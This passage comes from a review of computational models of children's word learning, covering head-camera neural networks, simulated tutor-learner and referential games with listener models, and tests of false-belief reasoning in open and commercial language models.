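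Frank's *Early Word Learning Through Communicative Inference*, a summary of a doctoral thesis, describes an analysis of 24 play sessions with children aged 6 to 18 months. Gaze and hand position carried some information about what the caregiver meant, but even a learner who knew exactly which cues to use would often have guessed wrong. Frank concludes that learners have to combine information across time. One simple way is to assume that a speaker is probably still talking about the same thing as in the last utterance.

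### A network trained on one child's video

All the models so far received tidy lists of objects that people had compiled. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, gave a neural network much rawer data, recorded by a camera on one child's head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They extracted 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances from 61 hours of video, which covered about 1% of the child's waking hours. The network had no variable for the speaker's intention and no separate information about gaze.

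One part of the network turns a frame into a list of numbers, and another does the same for an utterance. Training makes the two lists more alike if the frame and utterance occurred together, and less alike if they didn't. This is a form of cross-situational learning, but the network doesn't keep a separate count for every word and object. Frames that look similar get similar numbers, so what the network learns about a word from one picture of a ball carries over to other pictures of balls.

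In the main test, the network had to match a word to one of four frames from the child's recordings. It was right 61.6% of the time across 22 categories, compared with 25% for guessing. A version trained on randomly paired frames and utterances scored 26.7%, so the network's success depended on hearing utterances together with the frames they occurred with. CLIP, a similar network trained on 400 million images and captions from the web, scored slightly higher, at 66.7%.

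The network did much worse with pictures of single objects on a white background. It scored 34.7% across 64 categories and above 50% on only 16 of them, while CLIP was nearly perfect.

The network also failed to learn "hand". The child's parents mostly used the word when the child was playing in sand, so the network linked "hand" to sand. One would expect this mistake from a learner that associates words with whatever is in view and can't tell that the parent means something else. Understanding the parent's intention could have corrected it, but so could more varied scenes. The network still shows that a learner can acquire a modest number of object names from real scenes without representing anyone's intentions. Vong and colleagues don't claim that the links between words and people's beliefs or intentions can be learned this way.

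### Later versions of the network

One child's recordings might have been unusually helpful, so Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, trained separate networks on about 500 hours of recordings of three children, using automatic transcripts. On a harder test with 41 categories, the networks reached 51%, 49% and 43%. With about three and a half times as much data from the first child as in the original study, the score on the original test rose only from 61.6% to 63.2%, though the network's design had also changed slightly.

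Vong and Lake watched some of the videos to find out why the third child's network lagged behind, and saw that this child's parents often talked to each other about things unrelated to what the child could see. Other families talk this way too. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, analysed 325 hours of recordings from 19 children and used CLIP to estimate how well each utterance matched the child's view. Only about one utterance in eight matched closely, ranging from about 8% in some families to 16% in others. The method probably misses some useful moments, because it considers only what the child saw during the utterance, and a parent may name a toy just before the child turns to it.

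Another criticism is that the network trains on the same shuffled recordings hundreds of times, whereas a child lives through each day once. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers's argument that this makes the results irrelevant to children. The researchers trained a network on the recordings in their original order. A simple version scored about 28%, barely above chance. A version that stored past experience and replayed it scored about 43%, against 57% for the usual method. But its memory could hold video equivalent to 60% of the recording, so it still revisited its experience very thoroughly.

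Two other 2026 studies added an option like Frank and colleagues' "neither". *Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, 2026) modified Vong and colleagues' network to follow individual objects across several frames and to allow an utterance to match no object. Accuracy on 15 categories rose from 70.2% to 72.8%. "Hand" improved from 23% to 31%, which is still poor, while "ball" fell from 86% to 75%. These figures come from one training run per network, so the 2.6-point gain could partly be luck.

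Pal, Banerjee and Pani (2026), in *GAVAGAI*, made a larger change to a network that learns by predicting the next word the parent says, given a frame. They estimated that 74% of the content words in the recordings named nothing visible. They divided each frame into 12 regions and added a step that assigns each word to regions or to a "nothing" option. In "oh look, are you hungry, there's the ball", for example, the network should assign "ball" to the regions showing the ball and "hungry" to "nothing".

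Pal and colleagues then added the parts of this step one at a time and tested each version with a choice of four pictures:

- The original network scored 32.4%.
- Forcing every word onto some region lowered the score to 28.1%.
- Allowing words to name nothing raised it to 41.5%.
- Also limiting how many words a single region could attract raised it to 48.7%.

The limit serves the same purpose as the tendency to give each object one name. Pal and colleagues' study is the best evidence that representing reference also helps a neural network learn from real video. But they used a vision system pretrained on a much larger set of images, and Vong and colleagues' simpler objective scored higher, though on a different test. In simulated scenes where 80% of words named nothing, the full method got only 7.5% of words right, compared with 5.8% for the original.

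Neither addition represents a speaker. The network learns that a word may refer to a particular thing or to nothing visible, which arguably made Frank and colleagues' model precise. None of these later networks receives the parent's gaze or any marking of joint attention as a separate input, so no one has shown with this kind of network whether social cues would help once it can represent reference.

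### What a child's camera already records

Vong and colleagues acknowledge that the child's own actions, attention and social engagement partly support their network's success. The camera moves with the child's head, so when a parent holds up a cup and the child turns to look, the cup moves towards the middle of the picture. The network benefits from the child following the parent's attention without having to follow it itself. The infant's gaze was one of the two most useful cues in Frank and colleagues' earlier model, and a head camera roughly records it in every frame.

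Tsutsui, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) studied this more directly in *A Computational Model of Early Word Learning*. They put cameras and eye trackers on 34 parents and their children, aged 15 to 24 months, while the families played with 24 toys. They trained networks on frames from the 1,459 occasions when a parent named a toy, blurring each frame away from the point where the wearer was looking to imitate human vision.

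Networks that learned from the child's view did better than networks that learned from the parent's. After 200 namings, they scored 16% and 8%, compared with about 4% for guessing, and only the child's view gave better results with more data. If only the parent's intention mattered, one might expect the parent's view to be at least as useful. But the child's view has other advantages, including that toys are often large in it. Large toys were easier to learn, at 30.5% against 18.8% for small ones.

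In a second, more revealing comparison, Tsutsui and colleagues took the moments when a child looked steadily at one toy while the parent named something. Networks trained on moments when the child was looking at the named toy scored 39.3%, while those trained on the same amount of data from moments when the child was looking at a different toy scored 8.4%. A learner that associates words with what it sees depends heavily on the parent or child bringing the child's attention and the parent's word together. The child was looking at the named toy in 60% of these moments, but the study does not establish whether the child had followed the parent or the parent had followed the child.

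The network did nothing to bring them together. Tsutsui and colleagues also gave it only utterances that named toys, after people had identified which toy the parent meant. It never had to distinguish these from utterances like "are you hungry?" that might not name anything in view. It used the child's gaze, so the study doesn't show that a network could learn to read the parent's.

Vong and colleagues' frames sometimes show a parent's face, so their network might learn to use the parent's gaze unaided, though perhaps not easily. General-purpose vision-language models tend to confuse where a person's head is pointing with where the eyes are looking, according to *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2025). Hands are larger and easier to see than eyes, and a network could learn that a parent is likely to name whatever a hand is holding.

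The success of networks with no social component therefore shows only that a network doesn't need social understanding to learn words when a child and parent have already solved part of the problem. Tan and colleagues' figure of one utterance in eight shows how much is left for the learner. Vong and Lake hope that future models will also learn from actions and social interaction. The child in the recordings could reach for a toy or look puzzled, and the parent might name the toy again, but the network can't influence what it hears next.

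## Simulated learners that acquire language by communicating

Vong and colleagues' network learned from recordings of other people's conversations. Some researchers instead give a simulated learner a partner, so that it can use language and find out whether the partner understood. Two of these simulations draw on Tomasello's theory and also build in a form of mind-reading. In one, the learner works out what its partner's questions mean, while in the other, it predicts how its partner will respond to the learner's sentences.

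### Working out a question from its answer

Beuls and Van Eecke, who argue that machines should learn language by communicating about a shared environment, helped design the first simulation. In *Language Acquisition through Intention Reading and Pattern Finding* (Nevens, Doumen and colleagues, 2022), a tutor and a learner ask each other questions about computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. The tutor already knows the language, while the learner starts with no words or grammar.

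In each round, the tutor and the learner see the same scene and one of them speaks. The speaker picks a concept, such as "metal", "three" or "yes", and asks a question whose answer is that concept. The round succeeds if the listener gives that answer. Otherwise, the tutor reveals the right answer, and the learner tries to work out what the question meant.

In this simulation, the meaning of a question is a small program that computes the answer. The programs use six operations: observe the scene, keep only the objects with some property, check that exactly one object is left, look up one of its properties, check whether any objects are left, and count them. "What color is the cube?" means "observe the scene, keep the cubes, check that there is only one, and look up its color".

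The learner never sees these programs. It has to find one that gives the right answer, and usually many do. Suppose a scene contains a yellow metal cube, a purple metal cube, a gray rubber cylinder and a green rubber cylinder. The tutor asks "What is the yellow cube made of?", the learner can't answer, and the tutor reveals that the answer is "metal". At least three programs fit:

| Which objects the program keeps before looking up the material | Answer in this scene | Where it fails |
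|---|---|---|
| Yellow cubes | Metal | Nowhere (this is what the tutor meant) |
| Yellow things | Metal | Scenes that also contain a yellow sphere |
| Purple things | Metal | Scenes with nothing purple |

The learner can't yet tell which program is right, so it stores one of them with the whole question. Linguists call this pairing of form and meaning a construction. Each new construction starts with a score of 0.5, gains 0.1 when it contributes to a success and loses 0.4 when it contributes to a failure. When a construction succeeds, rivals that could have done the same job lose 0.1. The learner deletes any construction whose score reaches 0, so a learner that chose "purple things" would drop that program after two failures in a row.

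### From whole questions to patterns

Suppose the learner chose the right program for "What is the yellow cube made of?" and later works out "What is the red cube made of?" The questions differ by one word and their programs by one property. The learner stores what they share as a pattern, "What is the X cube made of?", and stores "yellow" and "red" as words that can replace X. Beuls and Van Eecke give a similar example of a toddler who gets from "bear gone" and "ball gone" to "X gone".

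These patterns and words make later questions easier to work out. If the learner now hears "What is the red block made of?", its pattern doesn't fit because it contains "cube". But if the learner has already learned "red" and "block" from other questions, it has to search only the programs that keep red things and keep cubes. It can then store a more general pattern, "What is the X Y made of?" Without this help there would be far too many programs to search. Nevens and colleagues consider this interplay between intention-reading and pattern finding their main contribution.

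However, the learner adds a new word to a known pattern only when no other word in the question is unknown. With two unknown words, it would have to work out which word goes with which part of the meaning. Nevens and colleagues leave out this problem, which is the kind of ambiguity that cross-situational learning tries to resolve.

### What it achieved and what the researchers supplied

Nevens and colleagues ran the simulation ten times, for 250,000 rounds each time. On average, the learner's success and the size of its grammar changed as follows:

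| Rounds | Successful rounds | Constructions |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 78% | 1,048 |
| 25,000 | 99.9% | 492 |
| 250,000 | 100% | 149 |

There were 10,044 different questions, so after 5,000 rounds the learner had seen at most half of them and must have been handling many new ones. The final grammar contained 31 whole questions, 85 patterns and 33 single words. The success rate settled at 100% only after about 200,000 rounds, because a wrong program can survive until the right question comes up in a scene that reveals the error.

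Nevens and colleagues gave the learner the six operations and the concepts for every color, shape, size and material in advance. It received each scene as a list of objects and their properties, so it didn't have to process images. The questions were already divided into words. The researchers also left out questions about comparisons, spatial relations and logical combinations, which they thought were unlike anything children have to deal with.

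Sharing the tutor's operations and concepts for building meanings may have helped the learner most. It guarantees that a program for the tutor's question exists and that the learner could find it. Children may have a similar advantage, since they perceive the world much as adults do.

The learner's intention-reading is also quite limited. Nevens and colleagues treat the answer as the tutor's intention, and the tutor reveals it after every failure. The learner doesn't have to consider what the tutor is looking at, knows or wants. One could describe the same procedure without psychological terms, as a search for programs that produce a known output. An earlier simulation by Spranger and Steels was closer to joint attention. According to a review, *The Computational Learning of Construction Grammars* (Doumen, Schmalz and colleagues, 2024), the tutor in that simulation described an object, the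 learner pointed to the one it thought the tutor meant, and the tutor corrected mistakes by pointing. But the learner started with a list of words and their categories.

Nevens and colleagues conclude that their results support the plausibility of Tomasello's theory. Their simulation shows that a learner can acquire a small language by combining intention-reading with pattern finding, but not that intention-reading was necessary, because they didn't test a learner without it. They note that neural networks which answer questions about images need huge amounts of training data, but those networks also have to learn to interpret the images.

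### Pattern finding when the meanings are known

A follow-up study, *Modelling Language Acquisition through Syntactico-Semantic Pattern Finding* (Doumen, Beuls and Van Eecke, 2023), gives some idea of how hard it is to infer the meanings. A similar learner received 47,134 questions of the same kind, each with the correct program attached, so it only had to find the patterns. It understood more than 90% of new questions after the first 500, and 99.6% after 2,000. Its grammar peaked at about 230 constructions and ended with about 100. On a separate set of 10,044 questions, it made no errors in going from question to program or from program to question.

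The learner that had to infer meanings passed 90% somewhere between 5,000 and 10,000 rounds, so it needed at least ten times as much experience. It also stored over four times as many constructions at its peak, many of them presumably based on wrong guesses. The comparison is rough because the learner in the follow-up had to recover the exact program rather than just the right answer, and it penalised rival constructions more heavily. Still, the comparison suggests that most of the difficulty in learning this small language is working out what the tutor means.

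*Modelling constructivist language acquisition through syntactico-semantic pattern finding* (Doumen, Beuls and Van Eecke, 2024) describes the same experiment in more detail and shows that word categories can develop without anybody defining them. By the end, "large", "small", "red", "yellow" and "green" could all fill the first gap in "Is there a X Y?", so the learner had something like a class of adjectives. But it could not learn recursive patterns, such as clauses inside clauses. It also had no general way to learn agreement, so in a language with many word endings it would need a separate construction for each combination.

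### Scaling up pattern finding without intention-reading

The group has since applied pattern finding to ordinary English. In *A Method for Learning Large-Scale Computational Construction Grammars from Semantically Annotated Corpora*, Van Eecke and Beuls (2026) used 154,391 utterances from news, conversations, weblogs, reviews and other sources, in which people had marked who did what to whom. In "Old Li Jingtang still tells visitors old war stories", for example, the annotation identifies the speaker, the hearers and what he tells them. From such examples, the program learns that "tell" can describe an event, that English allows a pattern with a subject, a verb and two objects, and that together they can mean passing on information. It can then analyse a sentence it has never seen, such as "Moses told the people every command in the law".

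The result was a grammar of 40,688 constructions, almost half of which occurred only once in the data. On 1,000 new utterances, it had an F score of 76 out of 100 for identifying events and the roles in them, without any tuning for the task. This is a large advance on handling questions about cubes. However, human annotators have already worked out what the speakers mean, so the program no longer has to, and it relies on an existing program to analyse the grammatical structure of each sentence. Van Eecke and Beuls write that approaches which learn from communication have so far produced grammars with very limited coverage.

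Doumen, Schmalz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their review. Every model they found that learned without annotated meanings used artificial sentences, and some also started with a list of words. They consider annotated text a necessary intermediate step, but think a full model would have to work out meanings from the situation, using speech, gaze, gesture and facial expressions. They suggest building virtual-reality environments for this. So nobody has yet scaled up the part of the theory that concerns other people's intentions.

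### A speaker with a model of its listener

The second simulation uses a referential game, in which a listener has to pick out what a speaker describes. Researchers trace such games to the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 writing. These games suit language learning because the listener's choice shows whether a description worked, so a learner can improve without anyone grading its sentences.

*Computational Language Acquisition with Theory of Mind* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) trains a neural network, the speaker, to describe photographs of everyday scenes to a listener. The speaker sees a target photograph and produces a sentence of up to 20 words from a vocabulary of 200. The listener, which has already learned from human captions, sees several photographs and either chooses one or declines to choose. The speaker receives a reward of 1 for a correct choice, a penalty of 1 for a wrong one,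 and a smaller penalty if the listener declines. If the listener is only moderately confident, it also gives the speaker a human-written caption of the target, much as a parent might rephrase a child's unclear sentence.

Liu and colleagues added a second listener inside the speaker, which learns to predict what the real one will choose. Before speaking, the speaker produces several candidate sentences and ranks them. If *x* is the target and *u* a candidate sentence, it chooses the one with the highest value of

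P_ToM(x | u)^w × P_speaker(u).

P_speaker(u) is the probability of the sentence *u* under the speaker's own language network. P_ToM(x | u) is the internal listener's estimate of the probability that someone who heard *u* would choose the target. The weight *w* determines how much that estimate matters.

Suppose the target shows a man with a baseball bat, and the other photographs also show people outdoors. The speaker is considering two sentences:

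| Candidate | P_speaker | P_ToM | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A man on a field" | 0.03 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.012 |
| "A man holding a bat" | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

The speaker chooses the vaguer sentence in both cases because the network gives it a higher probability. Liu and colleagues also tried a weight of 1,000, at which differences in P_speaker hardly matter and the speaker would mention the bat.

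The whole system trains on three objectives at once:

O = λ × O_CG + (1 − λ) × O_LI + O_ToM.

O_CG is the average reward from the game. O_LI measures the probability the speaker's network assigns to the captions the speaker receives from the listener. O_ToM trains the internal listener to match the real listener's choices. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, balances learning from success against learning from captions. The weight *w* starts at 0 and rises gradually because the internal listener's predictions are poor early in training.

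### How much the listener model adds

Liu and colleagues trained some speakers on randomly chosen photographs, which are easy to tell apart, and others on photographs similar to the target, which are hard to distinguish. The table shows how often the real listener then chose correctly. The fluency score is based on how well a language model can predict the words from one another.

| Speaker | Accuracy, easy training | Accuracy, hard training | Fluency, easy training | Fluency, hard training |
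|---|---|---|---|---|
| No internal listener | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 1.87 |
| Internal listener trained but ignored (w = 0) | 0.85 | 0.83 | 1.73 | 1.99 |
| Equal weight (w = 1) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 2.09 | 2.25 |
| Internal listener dominates (w = 1,000) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 2.07 | 2.23 |
| Copy of the real listener dominates | 0.89 | 0.87 | 1.91 | 2.26 |

With human captions, the listener was right 92% of the time, and the captions had a fluency of 2.52.

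Speakers whose internal listener dominated were seven percentage points more accurate than speakers without one, after both easy and hard training. Speakers that trained an internal listener but then ignored it gained four of those points after easy training and two after hard training, so using the listener added only three points in the easy case and five in the hard case.

The remaining points can't come from considering the listener. The speaker that ignores its internal listener still produces several sentences and keeps the one it finds most probable, which probably filters out some bad ones. Liu and colleagues included this version to separate the effect of the listener model from the effect of changing how the speaker chooses sentences. They measure the gains they emphasise, 3.0% and 4.6%, against this version, so they don't exaggerate the listener model's effect. However, they write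 that the listener model appears to help more after easy training, while both their percentages and the table show the opposite.

The table gives one figure for each setting and doesn't show how much results vary between training runs, so differences of one or two points may mean little. A gain of five points out of a possible eleven is more convincing. It also makes sense that predicting the listener helps most when the speaker has learned to distinguish similar photographs.

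Making the game harder may also provide some of the benefit of an internal listener. Speakers trained on similar photographs without an internal listener reached between 80% and 86%, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. Photographs with similar captions gave the best result. Choosing the training photographs well therefore improved results by up to five points, about as much as using the listener model.

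It is also unclear how much the internal listener helped the speaker learn language, rather than choose among sentences it could already produce. Researchers could find out by training a speaker with the internal listener and testing it without one, but no row in the table reports such a test. The speakers' overlap with human captions, where 1 is a perfect match, rose only from 0.25 or 0.26 when the listener had no influence to 0.27 when it dominated.

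Like the learner that worked out questions, this speaker had a lot of help, from a vision network already trained to analyse photographs and a partner that was competent from the start. Liu and colleagues gave the speaker a 200-word vocabulary, partly because that is closer to a toddler's vocabulary than to any modern language model's, and partly to limit how many sentences it had to explore.

### Predicting a listener and understanding a speaker

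Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence that theory of mind can play an important role in simulated language learning. But their speaker uses theory of mind to choose what to say, whereas the experiments by Baldwin, Tomasello and others tested whether children understand what someone else means. A child can work out that her mother means the duck without being able to predict which of her own sentences her mother will understand.

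A learner can also model other people in order to understand them. The standard mathematical account is the Rational Speech Act model, which Frank and Goodman proposed in 2012. Suppose a speaker can use only one word to pick out a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. If the speaker says "blue", a listener who considers only the literal meaning will think the two blue shapes are equally likely to be the one meant.

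A more sophisticated listener asks what the speaker could have said instead. A speaker who meant the blue circle could have said "circle", which fits only one picture. If speakers choose words in proportion to how likely a literal listener is to pick the right picture, they will say "blue" one third of the time for the blue circle and half the time for the blue square. The listener who hears "blue" should then give the square a probability of

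(1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6,

and the circle 0.4. This is pragmatic inference, and children may do something similar when they hear "dax" and choose an unfamiliar object over a bird.

*Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) describes an image game with listeners of this kind, which have an internal model of the speaker. These listeners are more like the children in word-learning experiments than Liu and colleagues' speaker is. But they consider only which words were available and which pictures those words fit. Unlike the toddler in the bucket experiment, they don't have to notice where the speaker is looking.

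### Later games and larger models

Several later projects use communication to train language models, though most focus on feedback. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) alternates ordinary text prediction with sessions in which a student model tries to complete a text and a teacher model then demonstrates. Both the trials and the demonstrations helped the student learn words. In *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), a teacher model rated a small model's stories, and a million words of this interactive training improved storytelling as much as 410 million words of text prediction. These results suggest that interaction can make learning more efficient, but neither student has a separate component for predicting what its teacher thinks.

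*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) describes a text-only version of the referential game, because image captions tend to be short and concrete and so offer few opportunities to learn abstract words or complex sentences. The speaker has to convey a proposition, and the listener has to work out which possible situations it describes. The speaker's reward depends on whether the listener succeeds.

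*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) gives a simulated speaker and listener a shared history. The pair describe the same set of images to each other repeatedly, and both can see their earlier descriptions and guesses. A speaker that remembers which descriptions worked can reuse them, as friends do when they settle on a nickname. This is closer to adapting to a particular person than anything in Liu and colleagues' game, where each round is independent.

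*Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) extends the technique of generating sentences and then evaluating them to larger models. It uses language models to propose descriptions in a referential game, then evaluates the descriptions in context. This removes the 200-word limit, but the model already knows the language when the game begins. Its performance can therefore show whether reasoning about a listener improves communication, but not whether it helps a beginner learn to talk.

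Large models can also play the game without a component for modelling the listener. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) summarises a study by Zhao and Conwell, who had pairs of people and pairs of AI models describe abstract tangram figures to each other. The human pairs' accuracy rose from 77% to 80% over six rounds. The model pairs didn't develop shared ways of referring to the figures to a comparable degree. The five models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now well behind the best available, so newer ones may do better.

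## What language models learn about minds from pretraining

Liu and colleagues gave their simulated speaker a listener to predict. Developers pretrain ordinary language models only to predict the next word, without adding anything similar. So if a base model can track a character's beliefs or work out what a speaker means, that ability emerged from pretraining.

Researchers can best study what pretraining teaches language models about minds by using open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the parameters, the values set by training, so anybody can run the model and see the probability it gives to each possible next word. A few developers also publish the training text and snapshots of the network saved during training. But the first public argument about theory of mind in language models was about commercial models that outsiders could not inspect.

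### The first stress tests

In February 2023, the month in which Kosinski reported that the latest version of GPT-3 solved most false belief tasks, Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered Kosinski's stories and gave them to that version, known as GPT-3.5. One original was the story of the popcorn labelled "chocolate", in which Sam can't see into the bag. In another, John puts a cat in a basket, and Mark moves it to a box while John is away. GPT-3.5 had answered both correctly. It gave almost the same answers after Ullman's changes, although they were now wrong:

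| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it is full of chocolate | 95% |
| Sam can't read | Sam believes it is full of chocolate | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her it holds popcorn | Sam believes it is full of chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it is full of chocolate | 87% |
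| The cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is in its old place | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is in its old place | 99% |

Ullman argued that a few failures like these should count for more than a high average, because a program that has only memorised a table of products can get 100 easy multiplications right and then fail on 213 × 261. Typing errors in the prompt could also change the answers. Ullman at first reported that GPT-3.5 failed a second question about the transparent bag, which asked what Sam loves eating, but the error came from an extra space in the prompt. Without the space, the model favoured popcorn, the right answer.

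Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) tested such changes more systematically in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintentional cues from its questioners. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right only 18.8% of the time on stories with a transparent container.

These failures don't prove that the models were only matching patterns. People also do worse on the altered stories, although models do worse still. A harder story may also test other skills, such as keeping track of more characters. Hu and colleagues add that the wording can mislead. If a story mentions that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the bag, a reader may assume that this matters and that Sam has to rely on the label.

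Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find out which step the models were missing by adding one hint at a time to the transparent-container stories. GPT-4 got about 20% right without a hint, and no more when the story said that anyone could see inside. It got 40% right when the story said that the character looked at the container, and 90% when the story added that she recognised what was inside. A hint of the same length, saying that she recognised what the label said, raised the score only to 27%.

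So GPT-4 could use the fact that the character knew the contents, but often failed to infer that she knew them from her being able to see them. Pi and colleagues treat this as a failure of common sense, but it is more serious than not knowing the word "transparent", because working out what people know from what they can see is itself part of theory of mind.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that GPT-4's training data probably included the published tests on which it did well. To get clearer results, researchers needed new stories and models whose training they could examine.

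### One story in four conditions

Trott and colleagues wrote new stories for their test of GPT-3, and several later teams have used the same set. It has 12 stories with 16 versions each, 192 passages in all. In one, David and Marta come home with wine for a party. David puts the wine in the garage and takes a drink from the fridge. Marta decides the wine should be cold and moves it to the fridge. David goes out for snacks, comes back and wants to serve the wine.

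The versions differ in two ways. In the false belief versions, Marta moves the wine while David is out, whereas in the true belief versions he watches her move it before he leaves. The passage then ends with an unfinished sentence, either "David thinks the wine is in the…" or "David goes to get the wine from the…" The first is called an explicit cue, because it mentions David's belief, and the second an implicit cue.

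| What David saw | Last sentence | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Not the move | "David thinks the wine is in the…" | Garage |
| Not the move | "David goes to get the wine from the…" | Garage |
| The move | "David thinks the wine is in the…" | Fridge |
| The move | "David goes to get the wine from the…" | Fridge |

Every version mentions each place twice. The garage comes first in half of them and last in half, so a model that always picks the most recently mentioned place will be right half the time. A model that has learned from Sally-and-Anne stories that people look where things used to be will also be right half the time, because it will get every false belief passage right and every true belief passage wrong.

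To score a model, researchers compare the probabilities it gives to the two places:

log-odds = log₂ [ P(garage) / P(fridge) ].

If a model gives "garage" a probability of 0.4 and "fridge" 0.1, the log-odds of "garage" over "fridge" are log₂(0.4/0.1) = 2. Any positive value counts as choosing the garage. The probabilities also show smaller effects. For example, a model may always prefer the fridge, but less strongly when David didn't see the move.

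Trott and colleagues recruited 1,156 people online to complete one passage each but kept only 613 of the answers, of which 82.7% were right. They excluded 513 of the others because those people had failed to answer questions correctly about where the object was at the start and at the end. Without that filter, 73.1% of the people who named one of the two places were right, slightly below GPT-3's 74.5%. The filter is reasonable, because most of the wrong answers to these questions named neither place, which suggests carelessness. Still, the 82.7% comes only from people who had shown that they could follow the story, while the models' scores include stories that the models may not have followed.

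### Results from 41 open models

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott and four co-authors gave the 192 passages to 41 open-weight models from five families, including both base and post-trained versions. On average, the models got 56.4% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Fourteen were sensitive to what the character knew, meaning their log-odds shifted in the right direction by more than chance would explain, even after correcting for the number of models tested.

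Versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters had the best score, 74.5%, and the base version did about as well as the post-trained ones. In the earlier study, the largest GPT-3 model scored 60.4% without instruction training and 73.4% with it, so it was unclear how much of GPT-3's success came from pretraining. OLMo 2's result shows that pretraining on text can be enough to reach that level.

Across the 41 models, each tenfold increase in parameters was associated with about eight more percentage points of accuracy. Once the researchers accounted for size, neither the amount of training text nor post-training made a significant difference. Rephrasing the last sentence as a question, which is closer to how people use post-trained models, raised those models' average accuracy only from 59.4% to 62% and didn't help the best ones.

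The researchers also tested whether patterns in text could explain why people are sensitive to what characters know. They predicted each person's answer from a language model's log-odds, the order in which the passage mentioned the places, and the type of last sentence. They then added whether the character saw the move, which would not improve the predictions if the model had learned from text everything that influences people's answers. Adding it significantly improved the predictions for all 41 models. Even the model that best matched people accounted for only 26% of the variation in their answers from passage to passage.

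One explanation for the gap between these models and people is that people use something text doesn't provide, such as social experience or an inborn ability. Another is that the text contains the information and these models failed to extract it. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, because it measures only what particular networks learned, not everything the text could teach. Larger models matched people better, which suggests that at least part of the gap is due to the networks.

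### Why the word "thinks" changes the answer

Patterns in text do seem to explain another feature of people's answers. Both people and models were more likely to choose the book's original location after "John thinks the book is in the…" than after "John looks for the book in the…", whatever John had seen. The size of this effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the range for the 41 models.

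The likely reason is how people use the verb. Somebody who knows that Bo went to the store would normally say "Alex knows that Bo went to the store". Saying "Alex thinks" suggests that Bo may not have gone. A model trained on many such sentences can come to associate "thinks" with mistakes.

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave the same passages to 17 open-weight models and found that this association can outweigh the information in the story. The table shows the percentage of 48 passages that each of four sizes of OLMo 2 got right at the end of pretraining.

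| What the character saw | Last sentence | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not the move | "goes to get" | 25 | 4 | 54 | 83 |
| Not the move | "thinks" | 29 | 56 | 94 | 98 |
| The move | "goes to get" | 77 | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| The move | "thinks" | 75 | 69 | 19 | 35 |

The 7-billion-parameter model nearly always chose the object's real location after "goes to get", the mistake three-year-olds make. The 13-billion-parameter model nearly always chose the old location after "thinks", even when the character had watched the move. It scored 94% on explicit false belief passages, so testing only those would suggest that it had mastered the task.

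The true belief passages make it possible to distinguish a model's general preference for one place from its attention to what the character saw. When the passage ends with "goes to get", the 32-billion model chooses the old place 83% of the time if David didn't see the move and 25% of the time if he did. This difference of 58 percentage points measures how much David's knowledge affects the model's choice. For the 1-, 7- and 13-billion models, the difference is 2, 4 and 44 points. After "thinks", the differences are 4, 25, 13 and 33 points, from smallest model to largest. For the people whose answers Trott and colleagues kept, the difference averaged about 65 points. The larger models therefore took more account of what the character knew, but this was less apparent after "thinks".

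The 13-billion-parameter model's four scores average 64% in these results, compared with 74.5% in the 41-model study. The two teams calculated the probability of a word differently, and the 41-model team tested the released version of the model, which had some further training. Two tests of nearly the same model on the same passages differed by about ten points, so small differences between scores don't justify strong conclusions.

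Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tested whether the association with "thinks" causes the errors, using a post-trained version of the 7-billion-parameter model. For each story, they recorded the activity inside the network at the end of the "thinks" version and the "goes to get" version, and subtracted the second from the first. They then added this difference to the network's activity while the model processed a "goes to get" passage from a story left out of the calculation. The model behaved more as if the passage had contained "thinks", getting more false belief passages right and more true belief passages wrong. Subtracting the difference had the opposite effect.

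In de Villiers and de Villiers' account, a child learns that the words after "think" can be false, but most of these models appear to have learned the cruder rule that those words are usually false.

OLMo 2's developers publish its training data, so Kouwenhoven and colleagues could check whether the model had already seen the stories. They searched the post-training data and found none of them. An index of the web pages in the pretraining data listed seven pages connected with the study, but none contained the stories. The model must still have read many other stories like the one about Sally and Anne. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest pretraining a model on text without such stories, which would show how much of the model's success depends on knowing the plot.

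### When each ability appears

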